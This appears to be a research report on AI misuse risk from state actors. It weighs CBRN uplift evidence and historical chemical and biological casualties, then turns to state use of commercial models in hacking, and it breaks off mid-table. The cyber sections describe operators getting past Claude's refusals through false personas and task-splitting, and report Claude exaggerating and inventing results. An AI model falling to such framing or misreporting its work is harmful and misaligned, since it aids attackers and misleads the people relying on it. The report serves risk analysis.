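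Real estimates can be this lopsided. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change losses from ransomware attacks on small businesses. The mean of their combined estimates was above the 75th percentile, and the tails grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. These attacks are common and fairly well documented, while estimates for a state biological weapons program would rest on much less data.

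### What evidence would establish C1

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recommends recruiting people who are not subject-matter experts and whose varied backgrounds resemble those of realistic attackers. That is good advice for supporting C2, but tests with novices cannot establish C1.

A developer also can't safely assume that AI helps more skilled attackers less. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no clear link between an attacker's level and the uplift from AI across its nine scenarios. Estimated risk did fall with the AI of late 2025 in the scenario closest to a state program, espionage by a top-tier attacker. This is only weak support for C1, because the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and the fall was partly due to the models' tendency to give narrower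 ranges than the baseline had.

Trials with specialists would provide more direct evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on expert-level uplift in biological, chemical and cyber weapons development, comparing a developer's internal model with public models and other sources of information. The paper addresses possible misuse by employees, but the same design suits C1. For a state, the comparison group would also need the tools that a state has and the public lacks.

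The trials would have to detect very small effects. If states have a baseline of 400, a gain of 40 is a 10 percent increase and a gain of 1 is a quarter of a percent. If novices add 1 after safeguards and the threshold T is 5, states can add at most 4, or 1 percent of their baseline, before the total exceeds the threshold. A trial with a few dozen specialists couldn't distinguish a 1 percent gain from no gain. If experts report only that a state would "gain little," we can't tell whether the gain is within that limit.

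A developer would therefore need to combine trials with other evidence. It could try to show that something the model cannot supply, such as a controlled material, limits what the program can do. It would need an estimate of the baseline for each excluded class, probably from a government, since a 1 percent gain adds much less to a baseline of 4 than to one of 400. It would then have to show that cautious estimates for all the excluded classes, plus the residual risk from novices, add up to less than T. This is not yet possible for biology on public evidence. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method in that field and found too little data to set any numerical threshold.

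The task gets harder as models improve, because developers can no longer point to obvious failures in testing. Anthropic was already uncertain in its judgment about Claude Opus 4.6, and Zhang notes that the company warned that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible with existing methods. Zhang also cites the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, experts could use capability tests to refute C1 but never to establish it.

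A developer in that position can still make an honest argument by narrowing C0 to the claim its evidence supports, that the assistant does not raise the risk *from novices on this pathway* above T. Anyone judging total risk would then know that they need a separate estimate for all other attackers.

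## Who has caused mass-casualty chemical and biological harm in the past?

States have caused almost all recorded deaths from chemical and biological weapons. In some periods terrorists and criminals carried out about as many attacks, but they killed far fewer people. If the past is a guide, a developer that excludes states from its safety argument leaves out most of the baseline risk. The evidence is strong for chemical weapons but much weaker for biological ones, because nearly all known deaths from biological attacks by states come from one program, which Japan ran in China until 1945.

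### Chemical attacks by states

The best-known count of gas casualties in the First World War, published in 1937 by the American chemical warfare officer Augustin Prentiss, is about 91,000 deaths and 1.2 million injuries. He assigned 56,000 of the deaths to Russia, whose records were poor, so a cautious range starts at 35,000 deaths, the total without Russia.

Nazi Germany murdered between 2.5 and 3 million people with gas, most of them Jews. The victims were captives, so the killing depended on the state's control over them and hardly at all on advanced weapons. These murders are poor evidence about what a state might gain from technical help, so the shares below appear both with and without them.

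Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. These attacks killed an estimated 5,000 to 20,000 people and injured an estimated 50,000 to 100,000. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people and injuring 7,000 to 10,000, most of them civilians.

Syria's deadliest chemical attack hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, in August 2013. The US government counted 1,429 dead from sarin, a nerve agent. Hospitals supported by Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients. Most outside investigators blame the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. A reasonable range for chemical attacks over the whole civil war is 500 to 2,000 deaths and 4,000 to 12,000 injuries. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks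 in Syria by early 2019 and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government.

These figures omit Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China, so they understate what states have done.

### Chemical attacks by non-state groups

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, killed about 20 people by releasing sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Insurgents in Iraq and Syria have used chemicals more often. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of chemical attacks in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, carried out another series between 2014 and 2017.

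Most estimates of the total come from two databases at START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research center. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) covers all terrorism since 1970. The other, POICN, covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Breaking taboos* notes that only 224 of these were actual uses. The rest include plots that the GTD misses. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes POICN's successor, which has 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, about 237 of them with chemicals.

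Researchers using these databases have reached very different totals. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analyzed an earlier version of Binder's data. *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) and *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) used the GTD. *Global Characteristics of Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Poison Use in Terrorist Attacks* (Aydin, 2020) combined the GTD with a RAND database.

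| Source | Coverage | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Attacks of all four kinds, 1990–2024 | 284 | 546 | 5,845 |
| Tin and colleagues | Attacks and plots of all four kinds, 1990–2020 | 565 | 980 | 7,649 |
| Tin and Ciottone | Chemical, 1970–2019 | 292 | 284 | 13,267 |
| Santos and colleagues | Chemical, 1970–2015 | 292 | About 2,000 | About 15,000 |
| Aydin | Chemical, biological and radiological, 1970–2017 | 446 | 4,093 | 31,903 |

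The highest death toll is 14 times the lowest, probably partly because of explosives. Binder counts only people known to have died from the agent itself, which excludes those killed by the blast of a truck bomb carrying chlorine. In a third of Aydin's events, the attackers combined the poison with another means of harm.

A single state attack may account for much of the rest. The averages that Santos and colleagues report imply about 1,350 deaths in six nerve gas incidents. Aum's attacks killed about 20 people, so nearly all of these deaths must have come from other attacks. The paper cites reports of nerve agent victims in Syria, so its total probably includes Ghouta. If so, a government caused most of the deaths in a study of terrorism. Tin and Ciottone list only four nerve agent attacks, and their death toll is about a seventh as high.

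Injury counts are no more reliable. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* gives the GTD's figure of 5,500 injured in the Tokyo attack. That nearly equals Binder's total for all attacks over 35 years, so the two databases must count injuries differently. Thousands of people went to hospital in Tokyo, many with mild symptoms or none.

Counting incidents is also misleading because it gives a minor attack the same weight as a massacre. Of the 292 attacks that Tin and Ciottone counted, 52 used acid, 27 used tear gas and nine used pepper spray or mace. Such attacks usually have little to do with the mass-casualty weapons that developers worry about.

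All these collections depend on public reports, so they cover countries with a free press and open courts more fully and can miss attacks in war zones. By 2017 the analysis firm IHS Markit had recorded more than 70 alleged chemical attacks by Islamic State alone, but Binder lists only 51 attacks of any kind in Iraq and Syria, by all groups, since 1990. Some of the allegations may have been false, and START's checks are stricter.

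START's main database also leaves out most purely criminal poisonings. Binder describes a trial database of 71 such events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, which caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. That is more than half as many injuries as the main database records for 35 years of ideological attacks. Counting only "terrorism" therefore understates the harm that individuals and small groups have caused.

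The database also counts some state proxies as non-state attackers. Tin and colleagues explain that it includes groups that receive materials or training from a state, as long as the state does not directly control their operations.

### Biological attacks

Japan's biological weapons network, whose best-known part was Unit 731, had a staff of about 10,000 by the end of 1939. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) describes its attacks on Chinese cities. The best-documented attack started an outbreak of plague in Ningbo in October 1940, and researchers there later identified 106 dead by name. In 1942 the army spread cholera and other diseases during a campaign in Zhejiang province. According to Tsuneishi, more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers fell ill after entering the contaminated area, and more than 1,700 died. These figures come from a captured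 Japanese medic, who thought the real toll was higher.

Tsuneishi gives no total for Chinese deaths, and other estimates vary enormously. Larsen and Kadlec (1996), in *Biological Warfare*, attribute more than 10,000 deaths to diseases from the program. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Germ Warfare Attacks* cites historian Sheldon Harris's estimate of at least 250,000 civilian deaths, and some published figures exceed 500,000. Japan destroyed many of the records, and epidemics were common in wartime China, so historians struggle to separate deaths the army caused from those that would have happened anyway. Separately, specialists widely accept that about 3,000 people died in Unit 731's experiments on prisoners.

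Other states have rarely used biological weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 uses or possible uses by states between 1915 and 2000, or about one every five years. Germany's sabotage in the First World War, for instance, targeted horses and mules. Later allegations, such as those against Rhodesia and South Africa mentioned in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, are hard to confirm.

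*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, revised 2001) is the fullest collection of cases involving terrorists and criminals. Carus investigated 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century and confirmed 180, of which 137 were only threats or hoaxes. In 21 of the confirmed cases, someone used or tried to use a biological agent. These attacks harmed 881 people, ten of whom died.

Most of the 881 were victims of the Rajneeshees, a religious sect in Oregon. In 1984 its members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep local people from voting in an election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. Criminals with no political cause, such as poisoners who wanted a relative's money, caused all ten deaths.

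Carus's collection stops at the end of 2000, just before the anthrax letters of 2001. Tin and colleagues count 19 deaths and 59 injuries from biological events between 1990 and 2020. Together, the two sources give at most 29 deaths and about 930 illnesses or injuries since 1900. Undetected cases could raise these totals, since a successful poisoning may look like a natural illness. But even ten times as many deaths would be less than a fifth of the toll from the Zhejiang campaign alone.

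### Accidents in state work

In 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, part of a secret weapons program, accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, and Carus notes 11 known survivors of inhaled anthrax. For more than a decade, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

The influenza pandemic of 1977, which is commonly estimated to have killed 700,000 people worldwide, may have been a much larger accident. The virus closely resembled strains from the early 1950s, but it should have changed a good deal if it had been circulating in people for more than 20 years. Many researchers therefore suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, probably in China or the Soviet Union, though nobody has established the source. If a state vaccine trial did cause the pandemic, that would be a failure of public health research and weak evidence about misuse.

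### How the shares change

The next table brings the estimates together. The non-state chemical figures include a few biological and radiological cases, too few to matter here.

| Case | Deaths | Injuries or illnesses | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical, state** | | | |
| First World War | 35,000–91,000 | 790,000–1.2 million | No reliable count |
| Nazi gas chambers | 2.5–3 million | Few survivors | Not comparable |
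| Iraq against Iran | 5,000–20,000 | 50,000–100,000 | No reliable count |
| Halabja | 3,200–5,000 | 7,000–10,000 | 1 |
| Syria's government | 500–2,000 | 4,000–12,000 | About 330 |
| **Chemical, non-state** | 284–4,093 | 5,845–31,903 | 237–353 |
| **Biological, state** | 1,800–250,000 or more | At least 8,300 | 18, some unconfirmed |
| **Biological, non-state** | 10–29 | 870–930 | 21 from 1900 to 2000 |
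| **Accidents** | | | |
| Sverdlovsk | At least 66 | At least 11 | – |
| 1977 influenza, if an accident | About 700,000 | Many millions | – |

The top of the range for non-state chemical attacks, 353, comes from *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025). The table uses only the paper's count of incidents because its casualty totals are inconsistent with its figures for individual attacks.

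The table below gives the lowest plausible share for states, found by pairing the lowest state estimate with the highest non-state estimate, and the highest share, found by doing the reverse.

| Measure | State share |
|---|---|
| Chemical deaths, with the Nazi gas chambers | More than 99.8% |
| Chemical deaths, without them | 91% to more than 99% |
| Chemical deaths since 1945 | 68–99% |
| Chemical injuries since 1945 | 66–95% |
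| Chemical attacks, with Syria's government as the only state | 48–58% |
| Biological deaths, without accidents | 98% to more than 99.9% |
| Biological deaths, with Ningbo as the only state attack | 79–91% |
| Biological illnesses among survivors, with Ningbo as the only state attack | About 6% |
| Biological attacks, 1900–2000 | About 46% |

States caused most of the chemical deaths in every version of the count, even those that exclude genocide and the world wars. The lower estimates of the state share since 1945 depend on Aydin's high total for non-state deaths, which may include some attacks by Syria's government. With Binder's total of 546 instead, the state share since 1945 is at least 94 percent.

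The state and non-state shares of biological harm are much less stable. If Ningbo is the only state attack counted, the Rajneeshees' attack means that terrorists and criminals made far more people ill than states did. Without Japan's program, there would be so few known deaths on either side that a single incident could reverse the ranking.

Sverdlovsk makes little difference to any of these numbers, but the 1977 pandemic could change them greatly. If it was an accident, accidents caused between 74 percent and more than 99 percent of all biological deaths in the table. A state program might then endanger more people through an accident than through an attack. A misuse argument that excludes state actors would not cover that accident risk, both because the harm is unintended and because it comes from a state.

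### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed at biology

Aum is the most informative non-state case because it had money, laboratories and trained staff, and wanted to kill large numbers of people. It killed people with sarin, but it is not known to have harmed anyone with anthrax or botulinum toxin, though it tried to use both.

When Carus revised his study in 2001, he thought too little was known to explain the failure. Later accounts point to several weaknesses that reinforced each other. Aum began with unsuitable material, and its members had scientific training but no experience of weapons work. They also had no reliable way to test whether a product worked before using it. Secrecy made these problems worse, because the leaders relied on a small trusted circle and could not ask outside specialists to check their work. The sect was better equipped for chemical work. Tin and colleagues note that the man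 who led the sarin work had a master's degree in organic chemistry.

People who worry about AI and people who don't can both cite this case. If Aum mainly lacked knowledge, a capable model could have found and explained its mistakes without the risk of bringing in an outsider. Better advice would have helped less if the group mainly lacked practical skill and sound management. The surviving evidence suggests that it lacked all of these, so the case doesn't establish how much a model would have added, though it does show that money and degrees were not enough in the 1990s.

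### From past shares to future ones

A group's share of past deaths is not the same as its share of the risk that AI adds. A developer who equates the two could conclude from this record that states are the main danger, so an argument that excludes them covers very little, or that novices have done so little harm that they hardly need covering.

Past deaths from non-state attacks are low partly because the attackers lacked the ability to do worse. Carus found several people and groups who wanted to kill on a huge scale, including R.I.S.E., a group that hoped to wipe out most of humanity. None of the attackers he studied produced an agent that takes real technical skill to grow. All those who made somebody ill had at least basic scientific or medical training. Anthropic assumed roughly the same level of training in the attackers its 2025 safeguards were meant to stop. A model that supplied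 the missing skill would remove one reason past deaths were low.

Lack of interest also explains part of the low toll, which a model would do less to change. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that chemical terrorism fell from 32 incidents in 2016 to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. Binder knows of 32 abandoned plots, at least 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons instead. Would-be attackers who can get a gun or a bomb may never want a model's help with biology.

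The record of state use is also an imperfect forecast, because it mostly reflects decisions by governments that no longer exist. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* points out that most biological uses by states came before the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975, and that the countries responsible have since ended their programs. Dividing 18 cases by 85 years gives about a 20 percent chance of state use in any year, which may be too high for the present. It could also be too low if a major war broke out, since most of the deaths happened in wars.

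We can't tell from the record whether states or non-state actors are more likely to release a pandemic agent deliberately, because no such release by anyone has been confirmed since 1945. If the yearly chance of a non-state release had been constant at p, the chance of seeing none in 80 years would be (1 − p)^80, which stays above 5 percent as long as p is below about 3.7 percent. The absence of confirmed releases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about one every 27 years. The same calculation applies to states.

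One event could also reverse all the biological shares. Carus cites a World Health Organization model in which an anthrax attack on a city of a million people kills 95,000, and no such attack has ever happened. If a non-state group killed a million people with a biological weapon, the non-state share of biological deaths would rise from less than 2 percent to about 80 percent, even using Harris's estimate for Japan. Expected harm depends heavily on such events, but past averages leave them out.

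The record is more useful for rebutting specific reasons to exclude an actor. A developer can't justify excluding states by saying they don't use these weapons, since Syria's government used chemical weapons hundreds of times within the last 15 years. A developer also can't assume that an argument about novices covers the whole non-state threat. At least 43 percent of the attacks in Binder's database took place amid an active insurgency, while individuals acting alone account for 14 percent of its events. Aum and Islamic State both had far more money and people than the novice in a typical misuse safety argument, so an argument limited to novices would exclude them as well as states.

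## How have state actors used commercial AI models in cyber operations?

State groups have used commercial AI models in their hacking since at least early 2024. At first they used the models to help with research and writing, but by late 2025 a model was carrying out most of the steps in an espionage campaign. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell the models, investigate misuse and choose which cases to publish. These companies have also caught criminals using the models in similar ways.

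### From research aid to hacking agent

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to research targets, translate documents, draft phishing messages and fix code. OpenAI judged that this gave them only limited help beyond what they could get from tools without AI. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including some that ran scams and influence campaigns. It still thought that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and weren't gaining new offensive abilities from it.

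Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to run teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The agents looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, broke into some and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

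The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also decided which data to take.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Some intrusions succeeded before the sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

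Some outsiders doubted this account. Dan Goodin's article for Ars Technica that month quoted security researchers who didn't believe attackers were getting so much more out of the models than everyone else. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence". But the company published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as server addresses, that let others look for the same intruder), so outsiders had little to check the attribution against.

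Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent measures only Claude's share of the work. A group that hands most of its work to a model may save a lot of staff time without breaking into any more networks.

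Lawfare, a national security publication, expects such errors to matter more to some states than to others. A state that attacks many targets at once can tolerate failing against some of them, which would suit China and North Korea. A Western agency pursuing one well-protected person has more to lose from a clumsy attempt.

### Russian espionage in 2026

The next major state case Anthropic disclosed doesn't fit that prediction well, because the group had specific, well-defended targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian operation the company calls GTG-20006. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, military intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defense companies.

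The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design and suppliers, and learned details of an unannounced product. It took over WhatsApp accounts, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also stole from a government technology authority in North Africa, taking more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

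Claude helped at every stage, from choosing whom to approach to organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, though people still made each targeting decision. The group also automated the maintenance of its malware. When a security product detected one of the group's programs, AI agents modified and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it. Defenders normally slow intruders by learning to recognize their tools, and this automation made that much less effective.

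The attribution has more outside support than the one in 2025. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Microsoft had separately investigated part of the same activity, the compromise of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and linked it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. This time Anthropic also published indicators of compromise.

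In both the Chinese and the Russian cases, Anthropic stopped the activity only after the group had stolen data. Its safeguards therefore had some effect on state actors, although in its published safety arguments Anthropic does not claim that they would. But nobody knows how much harm they prevented, since a banned group can open new accounts or switch to another company's model.

Another operation in Anthropic's September report is harder to classify. GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organizations, including government agencies in several regions. They took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Their AI agents also searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

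Anthropic calls this espionage and says some of the material the team collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic does not name a sponsor, and the operators could have been working directly for the state, as a proxy, or on their own to build a reputation.

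### How Google's assessment changed

Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) regularly reports on how attackers use AI. The reports draw on misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and on break-ins investigated by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, so they sometimes cover attackers who used other companies' models. The table lists Google's findings about state groups alongside its overall judgment at the time.

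| Report | Examples of state-linked use | Google's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups used Gemini to research targets and build tools | No "breakthrough capabilities" among state groups yet |
| May 2026 | Chinese and North Korean groups looked for software flaws; Russia-linked groups used AI-written filler code to disguise malware aimed at Ukraine | A shift to "industrial-scale" use by attackers generally |
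| September 2026 | A Chinese group experimented with automating break-ins; a North Korean group used AI in stealing cryptocurrency | Advanced attackers are starting to use AI agents |
| November 2026 | A China-linked group was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage | A "critical inflection point" |

Most of the state use described in the February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* was routine support work for hacking. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters researched job roles and salaries at defense companies. One Chinese group used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, although Gemini refused its requests for prohibited tools. CyberScoop concluded from the report that in nearly all cases Gemini was one tool among many.

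Google's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes some state groups using models on a larger scale than before. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google judged that the resulting collection of attack tools would have been impractical to manage without AI. A suspected Chinese group also used AI agents with little human oversight against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

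According to accounts of Google's September 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, state groups still use AI models for both routine and more ambitious work. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes Chinese groups that used them to profile targets, translate deceptive messages, write malware and produce propaganda. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's judgment that advanced attackers were only starting to adopt AI agents, which was more cautious than some of the headlines.

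*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a November case in which a system watched for software updates, worked out which flaw each update had fixed, and attacked computers that still had it. Google believes this was the first attack run from start to finish without human involvement. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, people had approved each break-in. The November targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state, and it isn't clear that a state was responsible.

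Google's February judgment of "no breakthrough" was about state groups and influence campaigns, while its November judgment of an "inflection point" was about attackers in general, so the change doesn't show that Google had seen states do anything different. Google's language also didn't grow steadily stronger. Three months before the "no breakthrough" judgment, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had announced a "new operational phase" because attackers were using malware with AI built into it.

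Even in November, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that the attacks don't rely on groundbreaking techniques but exploit unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale" (quoted in Mancini, 2026, in *Google*). The quality of attack programs can also suffer. After the makers of PHP, a widely used web programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. According to Otto, AI had probably written them, and most didn't work.

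In August 2026, Google also counted 22 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them. The monthly average was 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. AI may explain part of this rise, but the totals don't show how many of the attackers used a model or how many worked for a state.

### Criminals and a lone activist

The first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI came from criminals. Google reported in May 2026 that they had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google discovered the exploit before then and alerted the software's maker, which may have prevented the attack. The exploit let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that the attackers had used a model, because the code had a textbook style, long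 explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It didn't think the model was Gemini.

Google told The Next Web that these criminals had a strong record of mass exploitation. SecurityWeek reports that another criminal group, TeamPCP, took less than six hours to plan, build and launch a campaign to steal login credentials, using a coding chatbot and a set of instructions for AI agents. Experienced criminals, as well as state groups, therefore found the models useful.

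Anthropic found several groups of hackers whom it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. They also reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another took data from thousands of organizations in a similar way.

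These attacks moved too quickly for account bans to help much. In one, the intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for correcting a dangerous deployment, which would be far too long here because a data thief can finish before the developer notices anything.

Some attackers also avoided having their own accounts by stealing API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. They then worked at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. A single French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign that targeted 42 organizations, many connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and set up a service where anyone could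 look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic cites this case when it argues that AI has narrowed the gap between individuals and states.

### The limits of company reporting

A company sees only part of what attackers do. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could observe only the use of Claude. Google's investigators see more, but they still depend on victims who call them in and on attackers they already track. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran an autonomous hacking campaign on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. American developers' misuse reports would normally not include such a case. The automated system that Google described in November also used some models running on the attackers' own machines, where no developer could monitor them.

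This gap probably hides more state use than criminal use. A state program can afford the computers to run a freely downloadable model in private, and it has more reason than a criminal to hide its plans from an American company. These reports include only the state operators who chose to use a monitored service and got caught. But the reports could instead overrepresent state use, because companies and their government partners care a great deal about foreign intelligence services and may investigate a suspected spy more thoroughly than an ordinary thief.

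The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says it reports the most notable and novel activity it has found, and that these cases "aren't typical misuse". Martin notes that it gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Without the total number of malicious users, or at least the number Anthropic investigated, a reader can't work out what share were state actors. Martin also notes that Anthropic analyzes individual campaigns in more depth than OpenAI does, so OpenAI's threat reports are even less helpful for this purpose.

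Commercial interests may affect how companies present their findings. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) warns of autonomous attacks and promotes a Google product for defending against them. That isn't a reason to think the cases are false, and disclosure also has a downside for the company. David Agranovich, a former White House official who now works on security at Google, wrote on social media that the public knew of the Claude cases only because Anthropic had investigated and stopped them. He warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless someone encouraged or required them to.

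It is also hard to tell whether an attacker works for a state. Google's evidence about the automated attack in November included Russian-language comments in the code. These comments may well show what language the programmers spoke, but they don't show who employed them, and an attacker can plant such comments to mislead investigators. Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue either, because individuals can now run operations that once required a skilled team. Investigators who rely on it could mistake a capable criminal for a state.

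The reports also contain little evidence about misuse of the most capable models. Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. All the cyber cases involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce the stronger models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, which may explain why no cases involved them. But it released Mythos only in April 2026, so attackers had less time to misuse it, and they may have done so without being caught. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed. This suggests that attackers want the strongest models, though it isn't evidence of what a state would do with one.

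### Whether states dominate the record

Counting cases is the simplest way to test whether states dominate. The next table lists the six operations that Anthropic named and described in the cyber part of its September 2026 report.

| Operation | Who ran it | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 organizations targeted |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, sponsor unclear | About 50 organizations targeted |
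| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Thousands of organizations lost data through one software company |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days |
| GTG-50021 | Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminals | Customers of a fake AI reselling service lost their Claude credentials |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organizations targeted, at least 14 entered |

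Only one of Anthropic's six cases is clearly linked to a state, or two if the Chinese team worked for its government. Google's February report profiles seven groups that used Gemini for research, phishing and tool building. Google links six of them to China, Iran or North Korea and leaves one unattributed. The state share is 17 percent in Anthropic's report, counting only the clear case, and 86 percent in Google's. Neither figure is a usable estimate of the state share of misuse, because the difference probably has more to do with how each company selects and groups its cases than with who uses AI. Anthropic, for instance, counts several clusters of ShinyHunters affiliates as one operation.

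The severity of an operation depends on the kind of harm being measured. The criminals in Anthropic's report probably affected more people than the Russian spies did, since the airline's systems alone held tens of millions of passenger records. The Russian operation could matter more to national security, because it gave Russia detailed knowledge of Ukraine's drone technology during the war. If that knowledge helped Russia defeat Ukrainian drones, it could have led to deaths, though nobody has shown that it did. None of the operations described here is known to have killed anyone or shut down a power grid, hospital or water supply.

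How automated an attack is isn't a good guide to its severity either. Anthropic found that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, and that automation mainly makes attacks faster and cheaper. An automated attack on a French entertainment website may be a technical first but do less harm than a slow, closely supervised theft of military secrets.

The published cases don't show that states dominate the misuse of commercial models, either by number of cases or by harm done so far. But they don't rule out that states dominate the worst attacks, which a safety argument most needs to consider. According to RAND's experts, most well-resourced state attacks stay secret. For example, a state could use a model to gain hidden access to a power grid and keep that access for a future war. This would cause no visible harm until then and might not appear in any company's report.

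## What is known of state-linked use of commercial models for biology and weapons?

State-linked researchers have used Claude for military work on conventional weapons and for biology that could serve a weapons program. Nobody has shown that any of them built a biological weapon or came closer to building one. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also described the Russian espionage campaign. As far as Anthropic knew, no other firm had published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons.

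Anthropic describes five biological cases but withholds the countries, the institutions, and the exact agents and methods. All the research was dual-use, meaning its results could help someone make a medicine or a weapon. The company calls the people involved working scientists and does not say they intended harm.

| Research | Institution | Model | Help from Claude | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
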